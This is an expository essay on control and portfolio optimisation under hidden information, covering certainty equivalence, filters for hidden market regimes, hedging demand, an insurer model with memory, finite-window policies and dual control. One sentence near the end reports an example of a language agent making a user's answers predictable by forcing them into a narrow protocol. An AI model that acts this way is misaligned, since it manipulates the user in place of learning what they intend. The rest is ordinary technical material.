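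The fraction π appears in the equation for wealth but not in the one for p. The investor's trades don't affect prices or the regime, so the filter produces the same belief whatever the investor does. The price record is also the same under every trading strategy, so the gap that Georgiou and Lindquist found in early continuous-time proofs does not arise. Lleo and Runggaldier describe this as a peculiarity of investment problems compared with engineering ones.

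Even so, they complain that writers on such problems seldom check that the new problem is equivalent to the original. They prove the equivalence for a broad class of models, including those with several assets, a benchmark index and expert forecasts, by showing that any admissible strategy has the same value in both versions. Their investor's objective is a form of power utility applied to wealth relative to the benchmark.

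The theorem requires a filter with finitely many parameters. One number is enough for two regimes, and d − 1 numbers are enough for d regimes. If the hidden drift could follow an arbitrary random process, the belief would be a probability density, and the control problem would have infinitely many state variables. Björk and colleagues say finite filters are very rare and name the finite Markov chain and the linear Gaussian process as the two main cases. Nearly all the earlier papers they survey used one or the other.

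The rewriting also changes which risks the investor can hedge. An investor who saw the regime would face two kinds of randomness, price noise and regime switches, with only one stock to hedge them. An investor who sees only prices gets all new information through Ŵ, and the stock moves with Ŵ, so a suitable strategy can reproduce any payoff that depends on the price history. The investor can therefore solve the problem in two steps, first choosing the best final wealth within the budget for every price path and then finding the strategy that delivers it. Sass and Haussmann used this method for a hidden Markov chain in 2004. Rieder and Bäuerle (2005), in *Portfolio optimization with unobservable Markov-modulated drift process*, solved the same kind of problem by dynamic programming, with the belief as a state variable.

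### Logarithmic utility

An investor with logarithmic utility maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is the same as maximising the expected compound growth rate. The logarithm of wealth at a horizon T is

log X_T = log X₀ + ∫ [r + π(μ − r) − ½σ²π²] dt + ∫ πσ dW

with both integrals running from 0 to T. The term ½σ²π² is the cost of volatility to compound growth. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the starting wealth, and the shortfall grows with the square of the position.

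The last integral has mean zero. In the first, the investor chooses π from past prices, so π is known at each moment given the investor's information. Averaging over the unknown drift then replaces πμ by πμ̂. The expected logarithm of final wealth is

log X₀ + E ∫ [r + π(μ̂ − r) − ½σ²π²] dt

Today's π affects only today's term in this integral. It doesn't alter any future μ̂, because the belief ignores trades. The investor can therefore maximise the bracket separately at each moment and on each price path. It is a quadratic in π, and its maximum is at

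π = (μ̂ − r)/σ²

An investor who saw the drift but still faced the price noise would use the same formula with μ in place of μ̂. This is the full-information rule, so certainty equivalence holds. Without the noise, the best position would have no limit. *Expert Opinions and Dynamic Portfolio Optimization Under Partial Information* (Wunderlich, 2015) gives this short proof for an interest rate of zero. The proof uses nothing about how the drift moves, so it does not depend on the two-regime model.

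With r = 0.02 and p = 0.6, the position is 0.06/0.04, or 1.5 times wealth, so the investor borrows an amount equal to half their wealth. After the day's 2% gain, μ̂ is about 0.090 and the position rises to about 1.76 times wealth.

The investor has to use the mean drift, not the drift of the more likely regime. The optimal position of 1.5 is the average of the full-information positions, 4.5 in a bull market and −3 in a bear market, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. If the investor took the bull position of 4.5 because a bull market was more likely, expected logarithmic growth would be 0.02 + 4.5 × 0.06 − 0.02 × 4.5² = −0.115, or −11.5% a year, compared with 6.5% at the optimum.

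Not seeing the regime still lowers the investor's expected growth rate. At p = 0.6, an investor who saw it would have an expected growth rate of 0.335, which is 0.27 higher than that of an investor who didn't. The difference equals the conditional variance of the drift divided by 2σ². As in the LQG problem, no strategy can change this loss from estimation error.

Wunderlich expresses this loss in money for a drift that follows a mean-reverting Gaussian process. In a numerical example, an investor who sees only returns is as well off as a fully informed investor with about 36% as much capital. Noisy expert forecasts at 10 fixed dates raise the figure to 47%, forecasts at 100 dates raise it to 70%, and forecasts at 1,000 dates raise it to 88%. The gains are large because prices contain so little information about the drift. Gabih and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is 90% confident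 that a stock's average return lies between 6% and 10%. If that confidence were justified and the drift were constant, this one opinion would be as precise an estimate of the drift as about 270 years of prices at a volatility of 0.2.

The rule for using the belief stays the same as more forecasts come in. An investor who had to choose which forecasts to buy would face a dual effect, but the basic model does not include that choice.

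### Why other investors hedge

Certainty equivalence fails for most other utility functions, and power utility is the clearest example. The utility of final wealth x is then x^(1−A)/(1 − A), where A > 0 measures risk aversion and logarithmic utility is the limiting case A = 1. Robert Merton showed that if the drift were constant and known, the best fraction to hold in the stock would be (μ − r)/(Aσ²). An investor with A = 5 would hold a fifth of the logarithmic investor's position.

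When the drift is hidden, the best achievable expected utility has the form f(t, p) x^(1−A)/(1 − A), where f depends only on time and belief. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for wealth and belief and maximising over π gives

π = (μ̂ − r)/(Aσ²) + (β(p)/(Aσ)) × fₚ/f

Here β(p) = ((μ₁ − μ₂)/σ) p(1 − p) is the coefficient of dŴ in the filter, and fₚ is the derivative of f with respect to p. The first term is Merton's formula with the estimate put in. Wunderlich calls it the myopic strategy and the second term a correction, which Björk and colleagues call the "hedging demand for parameter risk".

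The correction exists because the same surprise changes both the investor's wealth and prospects. When the price rises unexpectedly, an investor who owns stock gains, and the bull regime looks more likely, so future investments look better too. An unexpected fall reduces both wealth and prospects. Someone with A above 1 will usually want to even out these two outcomes and can do so by holding less stock. Someone with A below 1 would rather have extra money when prospects are good and so holds more.

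With logarithmic utility, f does not depend on p and the correction disappears. Björk and colleagues show why with a formula in which the correction comes from the randomness of

H = E⁰[ exp( ((1 − A)/A) ∫ (r + (μ̂ − r)²/(2Aσ²)) ds ) ]

The integral adds up the quality of investment opportunities from the present to the horizon. E⁰ is an average under adjusted probabilities, given the prices so far. News about the drift changes H, and the investor hedges those changes. When A = 1, the factor (1 − A)/A is zero, so H is always 1 and there is nothing to hedge. The formula holds even when the drift is not Markov.

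In Bar-Shalom and Tse's terms, the correction is caution rather than probing, because the investor receives the same information whatever position they hold. For an investor with A below 1, however, this "caution" means taking a larger position.

### An unknown drift that never changes

The size of the correction is easiest to compute if the drift is constant and the belief about it is Gaussian. Let the excess drift divided by volatility, (μ − r)/σ, have mean m and variance v in the investor's belief. The filter for a constant drift is simple: m changes by v dŴ, and after a further s years of prices the variance falls to v/(1 + vs). With τ years left, f takes the form exp(a + b m²/2), where a and b depend on v and τ but not on m. Matching the terms in m² in the Bellman equation gives

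b = −(A − 1)τ / (A + (A − 1)vτ)

The correction multiplies Merton's position by 1 + vb, and the best fraction is

π = (m/σ) / (A + (A − 1)vτ)

Suppose m = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and v = 0.0625. The investor then expects an excess return of 6% a year, and the standard deviation of that estimate is 5 percentage points. Someone who started with no opinion would have about the same uncertainty after seeing 16 years of prices. For A = 5, putting the estimate into Merton's formula gives a share of wealth in stock of 1.5/5 = 0.30. With ten years to go, the optimal share is 1.5/(5 + 4 × 0.625) = 0.20, so an investor who ignored the hedging term would hold 50% more stock than is optimal.

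| Risk aversion A | Estimate put into Merton's formula | Optimum, 1 year left | Optimum, 10 years left | Optimum, 30 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 8.00 | none |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For A = 0.5 there is no optimum at 30 years because the investor can make expected utility as large as desired once the horizon reaches 16 years. A Gaussian belief gives some probability to enormous drifts, and with risk aversion this low, those cases dominate expected utility. The formula applies only to horizons shorter than 16 years.

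When A is above 1, the position shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because the estimate has more time to move and the investor's later wealth depends more on where it goes. This model therefore does not support the usual advice to hold more stock when retirement is far off.

The correction can change the portfolio a lot and still matter little to the investor. At A = 5, following the uncorrected rule for the full ten years is as bad as giving up about 0.3% of initial wealth and then investing optimally. Over thirty years the equivalent loss is about 1.8%. Expected utility is flat near its maximum, so a sizeable error in the position lowers it only slightly. The loss is small for these numbers but may not be in general. The investor who treated the probable regime as certain made a much larger error.

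In *Dynamic Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty and the Economic Value*, Cvitanic, Lazrak and colleagues also derived a closed-form portfolio for investors who are uncertain about expected returns, and found that hedging can account for a substantial share of demand. Rieder and Bäuerle compared investors who know a constant drift with those who don't and determined the sign of the effect, without requiring beliefs about the drift to be Gaussian.

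### How special the logarithm is

Kuwana (1995), in *Certainty Equivalence and Logarithmic Utilities in Consumption/Investment Problems*, proved that logarithmic utility is both necessary and sufficient for certainty equivalence. Sufficiency holds for a hidden drift of very general form, as the pointwise argument suggests, while the proof of necessity assumes a simple Bayesian model of the drift. The necessity result refutes any claim that certainty equivalence holds in general for other utilities. Investors with other utilities might still be able to treat the estimate as the true drift in special models, such as the trivial one where the drift is known in advance.

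One can try to preserve the principle by changing the estimate. Dokuchaev (2018), in *Optimal portfolio with unobservable market parameters and certainty equivalence principle*, shows that for some power utilities the investor can still put a single number into the full-information rule, provided the number is a conditional mean under altered probabilities. His explicit solution covers risk aversions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the prior is Gaussian, a Kalman filter with modified parameters gives the corrected estimate.

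In the constant-drift example with A = 5, putting a corrected estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.3 into Merton's formula also gives the optimum, 0.2/(5 × 0.2) = 0.20. But the correction depends on risk aversion and on the time left. Two investors with the same belief but different risk aversion would need different "estimates", and the same investor would need a different one next year. The procedure makes calculation easier, but it loses the main practical advantage of the reduction to full information, which is that every investor can use the same filter. Economists have also called that reduction "separation", and this usage led to a dispute once they moved from one investor to a whole economy.

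### When everyone is estimating

Gennotte (1984) titled his working paper *Continuous time production economies under incomplete information I: a separation theorem*. His *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Incomplete Information*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 1986, places investors in a dynamic equilibrium where hidden expected returns follow a linear Gaussian process, so the Kalman filter applies. Feldman (1986) wrote the published discussion of that article. The same year, Feldman and Michael Dothan published what Björk and colleagues believe to be the first finance paper on problems of this kind. It models interest rates when nobody observes the economy's productivity.

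In 2007 Feldman argued that separation theorems are irrelevant to equilibrium models with incomplete information, and that these models need a change of state variables instead. The economist replaces the hidden quantities with investors' beliefs about them, then solves the resulting economy as one with full information. The objection is partly about terminology, since the reduction to full information is itself a change of state variables. But it also concerns the real mistake of solving the economy as though everyone saw the hidden state and then substituting the estimate for it.

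The two-regime market shows what can go wrong. Suppose that everyone has logarithmic utility and the same belief, and that the stock stands for a production process that pays the same return however much people invest in it. At p = 0.6 and an interest rate of 0.02, everyone wants to hold 1.5 times their wealth in the stock and to borrow the difference. That is impossible, because nobody is willing to lend. The interest rate has to rise until the desired position is exactly 1, which happens at

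r = μ̂ − σ² = 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04

A small investor takes the interest rate as given, but in the economy as a whole the rate depends on the common belief. After the day with the 2% return, μ̂ is about 0.090 and the rate rises to about 0.050, although the true regime may not have changed.

If everyone could see the regime, the rate would be 0.16 in a bull market and −0.14 in a bear market. Averaging these values with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.04, so inserting the belief into the full-information solution happens to give the correct rate today. But the full-information rate changes only when the regime switches, about once a year, while the actual rate moves a little with every return. The price of a long-term bond depends on how the rate will move, so this method will misprice the bond.

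The contrast is sharper if the true drift never changes, because the interest rate would then be constant under full information. With a hidden drift, the rate is random, because each return changes what people believe about productivity. If their uncertainty about the drift has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as in the Gaussian example, the rate will typically move by about 1.2 points in the first year. The full-information solution has no term for interest-rate risk, so an economist who inserted an estimate of the drift into that solution would miss this risk.

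## An insurer whose wealth depends on its own past

The small investor could ignore the past because current wealth and the current belief fully determined the investor's prospects. This is a Markov assumption, and many decision-makers don't satisfy it. An insurer may pay out money after a good year and raise capital after a bad one, so its cash flow today depends on its past wealth. *Risk-Based Optimal Portfolio of an Insurer with Regime Switching and Noisy Memory* (Kufakunesu, Guambe and Mabitsela, 2019) studies such an insurer in a market with hidden regimes.

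### The insurer's cash flow

The regime might be an expansion or a recession. It sets the drift μ of the stock, the rate at which the stock price jumps, and the rate and typical size of insurance claims. The insurer sees prices and claims but not the regime. Leaving out the price jumps, its wealth X follows

dX = [c + rX + π(μ − r) − φ] dt + πσ dW − dC

Here c is premium income, π is the amount of money in the stock (no longer a fraction of wealth) and C is the running total of claims. The new term is φ, the rate at which money leaves the company, or enters it if φ is negative:

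φ = a(X − Ȳ) + b(X − U)

U is the insurer's wealth a fixed time d ago, and a and b are weights. Ȳ is a rescaled version of the noisy memory term

Y(t) = ∫ e^(−ζ(t−s)) X(s) dB(s)

where the integral runs from t − d to t, the exponential discounts older values and B is a Brownian motion. Although Kufakunesu and colleagues call Ȳ an average, it behaves unlike one. If wealth had been exactly 100 for the past year, an ordinary average would be 100. With d = 1 and ζ = 0, Ȳ is 100 times the change in B over the year, which has mean zero and standard deviation 100. Past wealth determines how widely the memory term swings, but not its mean.

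The insurer tries to minimise the risk of X + κY at a final date, where κ is another weight. Risk here means the worst expected loss over a range of alternative probability models, after each model's expected loss is reduced by a penalty if the model differs greatly from the original.

### Replacing hidden rates and weighing the regimes

The reduction starts as it did for the small investor, by replacing μ with its conditional mean μ̂ and the noise dW with the surprise dŴ. It also replaces the claim rate with its conditional mean. In the paper's numerical example, claims arrive at a rate of 0.5 in an expansion and 0.7 in a recession, and the insurer gives the expansion a probability of 0.7, so the expected rate is 0.56. The running count of claims minus the expected rate accumulated over time has no predictable drift, so it plays the same role as Ŵ. Kufakunesu and colleagues treat jumps in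 the stock price in the same way.

They compute the regime probabilities with the reference-measure method. It begins with an artificial probability model in which prices and claims carry no information about the regime. To correct for this, one weights each possible history by Γ, the likelihood of the data under the true model divided by their likelihood under the artificial one. Let Λ be a vector with a 1 in the position of the current regime and zeros elsewhere. The weights of the regimes are

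q(t) = E*[Γ(t)Λ(t) | data up to t]

where E* is an expectation in the artificial model. Dividing q by the sum of its entries gives the belief.

Suppose the weights start at 0.7 and 0.3, and that claims arrive at rate 1 in the artificial model. A claim multiplies the weights by 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.35 and 0.21, so the probability of an expansion falls to 0.35/0.56 = 0.625. With the drifts and volatility of the earlier bull and bear markets, a 2% stock gain the same day multiplies the weights by a further 1.103 and 0.951, which raises the probability to 0.66. A year without claims would instead raise it from 0.70 to 0.74, ignoring prices and changes of regime.

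The method is convenient because the weights need to be divided by their sum only at the end. Krishnamurthy, Leoff and Sass (2016), in *Filterbased Stochastic Volatility in Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Models*, give the equation for an investor who sees only returns. Apart from switching, the weight qᵢ of regime i changes by (μᵢ/σ²) qᵢ dR. This is linear in the weights, whereas the Wonham filter contains the product p(1 − p). Kufakunesu and colleagues also divide each weight by the likelihood its regime would have had if it had lasted from the start. The quotients change only because of switching, and they satisfy a linear ordinary differential equation with no noise term.

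### Why the memory needs its own noise

The wealth equation still contains the memory term. If its noise B is independent of the price noise W, the equation for Y contains nothing hidden, because B behaves the same way in every regime. Kufakunesu and colleagues assume independence for this reason. They also think the assumption is more realistic, since whatever delays the insurer's information may be unrelated to what moves the stock.

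Suppose instead that B and W are the same. The memory term then follows

dY = −ζY dt + X dW − e^(−ζd) X(t−d) dW(t−d)

and the insurer cannot read W from prices, because dW = dŴ − ((μ − μ̂)/σ) dt. In the earlier market with p = 0.6, dW equals dŴ − 0.6 dt if the regime is bull and dŴ + 0.9 dt if it is bear. For an insurer with wealth of 100, the term X dW therefore contributes a drift of −60 a year in one regime and +90 in the other, for the same price record. The regime is back in the equation, and Kufakunesu and colleagues conclude that filtering no longer produces a problem with complete observations.

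This conclusion is a little too strong. If the memory term affects the cash flow, an insurer that sees its own accounts can work out Y. It can then recover the price noise, subtract it from the stock's return and identify the regime without having to estimate it. If the memory term enters only the final risk measure, the insurer can't see it and needs a joint belief about Y and the regime. That belief is much larger than a list of regime probabilities, because Y depends on the regime's whole path over the window. A filter for the regime alone is therefore inadequate, but a filter for Y and the regime together would restore the reduction.

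Even with independent noise, the insurer's problem isn't Markov in X, Y and the belief. The last term of dY involves wealth and noise from a time d ago, so the state has to include a record of both over the window. Kufakunesu and colleagues avoid this by wrongly treating the noise leaving the window as the noise entering it. With constant wealth of 1 and ζ = 0, their simplified equation implies that Y stays constant, but the true Y is B(t) − B(t−d), which keeps fluctuating.

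The insurer's explicit investment rule, for a quadratic penalty, also needs caution because its derivation optimises each moment separately and leaves out the effect of today's investment on later wealth. The rule therefore uses the regime probabilities but none of the memory parameters. Without jumps, claims or memory, minimising the risk measure with this penalty is equivalent to maximising exponential utility. Björk and colleagues' solution for exponential utility contains a discount factor e^(−r(T−t)) and a hedging term for changes in the belief, but the insurer's rule has neither. The reduction to full information is sound with independent noise, but it doesn't justify putting the estimate into a rule that omits the effect of investment on later wealth.

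### Volatility and interest rates that reveal the regime

Kufakunesu and colleagues let the regime affect drift and jumps but not volatility. They argue that a regime-dependent volatility would make the filter complicated or perhaps impossible, and that volatility can in principle be determined from the price path. But if volatility depended on the regime and could be determined this way, continuously observed prices would reveal the regime, as with the small investor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this result formally. The filter would then be unnecessary rather than complicated or impossible.

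An investor who observes returns only at fixed intervals can't be certain of the regime, but may soon be nearly certain. Suppose volatility is 0.2 in one regime and 0.3 in the other, the first regime prevails, and the investor starts with even odds. Twenty daily returns typically bring the odds to about 13 to 1 in favour of the first regime. The 78 five-minute returns from one trading day bring them to more than 20,000 to 1. A strategy derived in continuous time assumes that the investor knows the regime, so it can be a poor guide for someone who uses daily data.

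Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose making volatility depend on the belief instead, for instance as 0.2p + 0.3(1 − p). Volatility then varies over time, but the investor learns nothing new from seeing it, because they already know p. The motivation is that volatility comes from the actions of traders, who can respond only to information they have.

Interest rates raise the same problem, and the insurer model is inconsistent about them. In its numerical example, the rate is 4.5% in an expansion and 9% in a recession. Björk and colleagues point out that an interest rate that depends on the hidden factor reveals that factor without noise. The insurer could therefore identify the regime from the growth of its bank account. The regime stays hidden only if the rate is the same in both regimes.

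### Returns with no Markov structure

In the insurer model, the regime is Markov and only the insurer's wealth has a long memory. Björk and colleagues make no Markov assumption about returns, so the drift may depend on its entire past in almost any way. They require that volatility and the interest rate be observable from prices, that the volatility matrix be invertible and that the drift satisfy a technical bound. Under these conditions, the investor can replace the drift with its conditional mean μ̂, given the full price record, because the argument that Ŵ is a Brownian motion does not require a Markov property. The small investor's two-step method still works because all new information arrives through prices.

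The investor loses a compact summary of the past. Suppose bull markets always last exactly two years. Two investors may both assign a probability of 0.6 to a bull market, but one thinks that, if there is one, it has just begun, and the other thinks it is about to end. They have the same μ̂ today but very different forecasts. Their beliefs have to cover the regime's age as well as its type, so each belief is a function instead of a single number. If the drift is less regular, the only adequate summary may be the full price record.

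An investor with logarithmic utility avoids part of this difficulty because the best position depends only on the current estimate μ̂. Other investors also need the hedging term. When a hidden Markov factor drives returns, Björk and colleagues obtain that term from an equation for a function of time and the whole belief density. The equation is linear, unlike the Bellman equation of a general control problem, but it is still very hard to solve because it has infinitely many state variables.

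### When a short record is nearly enough

One shortcut is to act on only the last N observations. This works well if the filter is stable, meaning that the beliefs of two observers who start with different priors converge as they see the same data.

In the first section's market, the probability of an up-move is 0.6 in the good regime and 0.4 in the bad one, and the flip probability is 0.1. Suppose two observers start with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 that the regime is good. After ten moves that alternate between up and down, their beliefs are 0.49 and 0.41. The gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.08, mainly because the regime may have changed since the start.

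Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use a theorem that bounds the rate of forgetting. On average, the gap shrinks in each period by at least the factor

α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q))

where δ(T) measures how much the distributions of the next state overlap when one starts from different states, and δ(Q) does the same for observations. To compute an overlap, one adds up the smaller of the two probabilities of each outcome. In this market the overlaps are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so α is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Kara and Yüksel prove that when α is below 1, the loss from using only a window falls at least as fast as a constant times α^N. Their first proof required heavy discounting of later costs. The bound in their later tutorial, Kara and Yüksel (2024), *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, does not.

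The guarantee can be very pessimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95, the tutorial's bound puts the loss below 1% of the largest possible total cost only for windows of about 220 moves, and there are more than 10^66 possible windows of that length. The example with the two observers suggests that much shorter windows would be enough. This market needs no window, because the exact belief is a single number. Windows are more useful when the belief is a function or when nobody knows the model. When the model is unknown, Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, converges if it treats the window as the state and explores enough, and that the resulting policy satisfies the same kind of bound.

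A filter may also be stable when α exceeds 1. Kara and Yüksel test a machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 per period while a sensor misreports its condition 30% of the time. Lengthening the window from zero to five periods reduced the loss, and the loss fell faster with a sensor that had a 1% error rate, although α was above 1 in both cases. They measured the loss relative to the longest window, so the experiment shows that the benefit of more memory levels off, but not how close the result is to the true optimum.

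Beliefs can therefore converge either because the hidden state's dependence on its past fades or because observations are informative. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) instead says that stability requires sufficiently noisy observations. The difference comes from how stability is defined. Several recent papers on learning, including *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), require beliefs to move closer after every possible observation, not just on average. An accurate sensor can violate this requirement. If two observers give a fault probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, and a sensor with a 1% error rate then reports a fault, their beliefs move further apart, to 0.50 and 0.09.

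*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that, under the stricter condition, the errors in both the reward and the constraint fall geometrically as the window grows. It leaves a weaker stability condition to future work. Results of this type seem to need some forgetting because, as *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) notes, important information could otherwise lie arbitrarily far back.

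### Which failures are fatal

A single decision-maker who knows the model and forgets nothing can always use the complete record of observations and actions as the state. In discrete time, that record determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next observation, which is enough to write the Bellman equation. Long memory in the insurer's wealth or in the regime therefore doesn't invalidate the reduction by itself, but it makes the state larger, perhaps too large to compute with.

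The reduction fails if the chosen summary omits information that still matters. This happens when an insurer's memory term is hidden and shares the price noise, but the insurer filters only the regime. It can also happen when the summary is a window of recent observations and important information arrives only once. Suppose a company discloses at the start which of two permanent regimes it is in, and prices carry no information about the regime. The full filter keeps the disclosure forever, but a window of any fixed length eventually drops it, and no later observation can replace it.

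## A large investor whose trades change the regime

The small investor and the insurer could not affect the regime, but a large fund whose holdings other traders watch and copy probably can. Altay, Colaneri and Eksi (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization for a Large Investor Controlling Market Sentiment Under Partial Information*, study an investor whose holdings shift the mood of the whole market but who can't see that mood directly.

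### The action enters the filter

The market is in a bull or a bear regime, and the price moves only in jumps. In the paper's example, each jump is 2% up or down. In the bull regime, up jumps arrive at a rate of 10 a year and down jumps at 5. In the bear regime, the rates are 5 and 20. Let h be the fraction of wealth in the stock, which is negative if the investor sells short. The market leaves the bull regime at rate a₁ − b₁h and the bear regime at rate a₂ + b₂h, so buying prolongs a bull market and shortens a bear market. In the example, a₁ = a₂ = 5 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1, so raising h from 0 to 20 lowers the rate of leaving the bull regime from 5 to 3 and raises the rate of leaving the bear regime from 5 to 7.

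Let p again be the investor's probability of a bull market. Between jumps it follows

dp/dt = (5 + 0.1h)(1 − p) − (5 − 0.1h)p + 10p(1 − p)

The first two terms are the flows into and out of the bull regime. The last term appears because jumps are rarer in a bull market (15 a year instead of 25), so a period without jumps is evidence of a bull market. When a jump comes, Bayes' rule updates the probability. From p = 0.5, an up jump raises it to 0.67 and a down jump lowers it to 0.20.

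The terms in h add up to 0.1h whatever the belief, so a holding of 20 times wealth adds about 0.008 to p over a trading day. In the earlier market, the small investors could all share one filter. Here, someone who sees the prices but not the large investor's holdings cannot compute p.

The problem still reduces to one with full information because the investor knows h. The investor's prospects still depend on wealth and belief, and the investor can observe both. Altay and colleagues require the filtering equation to have a single solution, which finite jump rates guarantee. Between jumps, wealth and belief follow a predictable path, so the investor can choose a plan at each jump and follow it until the next. Altay and colleagues prove that the value of the best such strategy is the only solution of the Bellman equation, in a generalised sense that allows kinks.

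They contrast this with an earlier model in which an investor sells off a large position and the sales directly raise the rate of downward jumps. Because the sales change the observation model itself, the observations depend on actions that depend on the observations, and this circularity rules out the derivation based on innovations. The reference-measure method, also used for the insurer model, still works.

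### Why the logarithm no longer helps

Suppose first that the investor has logarithmic utility and no influence, and that the interest rate is zero. The best position maximises

λ⁺ log(1 + 0.02h) + λ⁻ log(1 − 0.02h)

where λ⁺ and λ⁻ are the expected rates of up and down jumps under the current belief. The solution is h = (λ⁺ − λ⁻)/(0.02(λ⁺ + λ⁻)). This gives 16.7 in a known bull market, −30 in a known bear market and −12.5 at p = 0.5. An investor who saw the regime would use the same formula with the true rates, so certainty equivalence holds, as it did for the small logarithmic investor.

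When its trades affect the regime, the investor must add 0.1h × Bₚ to the quantity being maximised. Here B(t, p) is the best expected growth in log wealth from time t to the end date, given belief p, and Bₚ is its derivative with respect to p. Because today's holding changes tomorrow's regime, the investor can no longer maximise at each moment separately and must solve the whole dynamic programme to find B for every time and belief.

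An investor who saw the regime would also have to plan ahead. The extra term would be 0.1h(β₁ − β₂), where β₁ and β₂ are the best future growth starting from a bull and a bear market. Putting the filtered jump rates into this full-information rule doesn't restore certainty equivalence, because Bₚ depends on the belief and β₁ − β₂ doesn't. With a short time τ left, β₁ − β₂ is about −4.0τ, while the correct Bₚ is about −4.8τ at p = 0.5 and +4.0τ at p = 0.9.

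The sign changes because uncertainty reduces growth. An investor who sees the regime prefers a bear market, since selling short in it yields log growth of 4.8 a year, compared with 0.85 from buying in a bull market. An investor who can't see the regime does worst at p = 0.75, where up and down jumps are equally likely and the best position would be zero if trades didn't affect the regime. Just before the end date, an investor whose belief p is above 0.75 gains by pushing the market towards the bull regime, whereas following the full-information rule would push it towards the bear regime.

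An investor who ignores their influence altogether also gives up some growth, and the loss is easiest to compute when the regime is visible and the horizon is long. Log wealth grows at 2.83 a year for an investor with no influence. An investor who has influence but keeps using the no-influence positions gets 3.33, because selling short in bear markets happens to prolong them. The best strategy gets 3.56. These growth rates are unrealistically high for a real portfolio, but the comparison shows that an investor can get much of the benefit of influence without planning for it.

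### Selling short to bring on a bear market

Altay and colleagues use power utility with a risk aversion of 1/2 and a horizon of one year in their numerical example. With no influence and a visible regime, the investor holds 30 times wealth in a bull market and −44 times wealth in a bear market. Solving their equations with influence gives −15 and −46 times wealth when the end date is far off. The investor sells short in a bull market, at an expected loss, to hasten the switch to the more profitable bear market. About two months before the end date, too little time remains to recover that loss, so the investor starts buying in bull markets, and the position converges to 30 times wealth as the date arrives.

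The same pattern appears when the regime is hidden. Investors who initially believe in a bull market sell short if the end date is distant, and those who initially believe in a bear market take larger short positions than they would if their trades did not influence the regime. Both strategies converge to the no-influence strategies near the end date because little time remains for trades to affect the regime. In the logarithmic case, this effect appears as Bₚ shrinking to zero.

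Influence raises expected utility whether the regime is observed or hidden. Altay and colleagues say that the gain is smaller when the regime is hidden, but they give no figures. This is plausible because an investor who misjudges the regime will sometimes push it at the wrong time. They also say in their introduction that influence makes the investor buy more in the bull state and sell more in the bear state. In this example, the investor does sell more in the bear state but does not buy more in the bull state. They also compare the filtering investor with one who uses average jump rates and ignores the regimes, and find that filtering never does worse.

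The example is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. With a short position of 46 times wealth, the investor loses more than 90% of their money if the price rises 2%.

### Moving a state and learning about it

In a linear system, a control input moves the state and the estimate by the same amount and doesn't change the uncertainty. With two regimes, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of a bull market, so any shift in p changes it. Suppose the large investor holds a position of nearly 50 times its wealth, the most the model allows. The market then almost never leaves the bull regime and leaves the bear regime at a rate of nearly 10 a year. Starting from even odds, the investor can be about 98% sure of a bull market after four months without looking at prices.

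This investor can predict the regime but has learned nothing about the market's initial regime. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can achieve perfect prediction either by identifying a hidden quantity or by overwriting it, and that an agent that overwrites it may retain no information about the original value. In one of the paper's examples, a language agent makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without working out what the user intended.

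At the opposite extreme, an action can improve the estimate without changing the state. In Bayer and colleagues' model, for example, the controller can pay for a less noisy measurement at each observation time.

The large investor knows how strongly the market responds to the holdings. If b₁ and b₂ were unknown, the investor would have to learn them too, and could learn nothing about them while holding no stock. The problem would then resemble the one for which A. A. Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control around 1960.

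### Dual control of an unknown gain

The simplest dual control problem is the one from the first section, where the controller observes y = θu + noise and learns nothing about the unknown gain θ from an input of zero. Suppose the controller wants θu to be close to 1 and pays (θu − 1)² in each period. If the belief about θ has mean m and variance P, the expected cost of an input u is

(mu − 1)² + Pu²

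A controller with only one period left should choose u = m/(m² + P). This is smaller in magnitude than the certainty-equivalent input, 1/m, because a large input is risky when the gain is uncertain.

Now let m = 0 and P = 1, so the controller doesn't even know the sign of the gain. The best input for a single period is zero, at a cost of 1. This input produces no information, so a controller that looks only one period ahead will have the same belief in the next period and will keep choosing zero forever.

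Suppose the controller tries u = 1 instead. The expected cost in that period is 2, but the variance falls to 1/2 and the mean moves away from zero. With noise of variance 1, the average cost of the best single-period input then falls from 1 to 0.66. If ten periods remain afterwards, the experiment adds 1 to the current cost and reduces later costs by at least 3.4 in total. If only one period remains, the reduction is 0.34 and the experiment isn't worth it. A small input adds u² to the current cost and reduces the cost of each later period by about u², so experimenting becomes worthwhile once two periods remain.

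Wang and colleagues recently characterised when there is no such incentive. Let J(m, P) be the expected future cost as a function of the belief. For sufficiently smooth functions, they prove that no input can change the average of J after the next observation if and only if

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, with the variance in the role of time. Within a broad class of functions, its solutions are the averages of some function of the true θ over the current belief, so the future cost may depend on the gain but not on how well the controller knows it. The function m² + P is an example, because it equals the expected value of θ². If the future cost is m² + 2P, information lowers it and the controller has a reason to experiment. The result concerns one step of the Bellman equation and doesn't show that certainty equivalence is optimal throughout any particular control problem.

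### What the 1974 theorem covers

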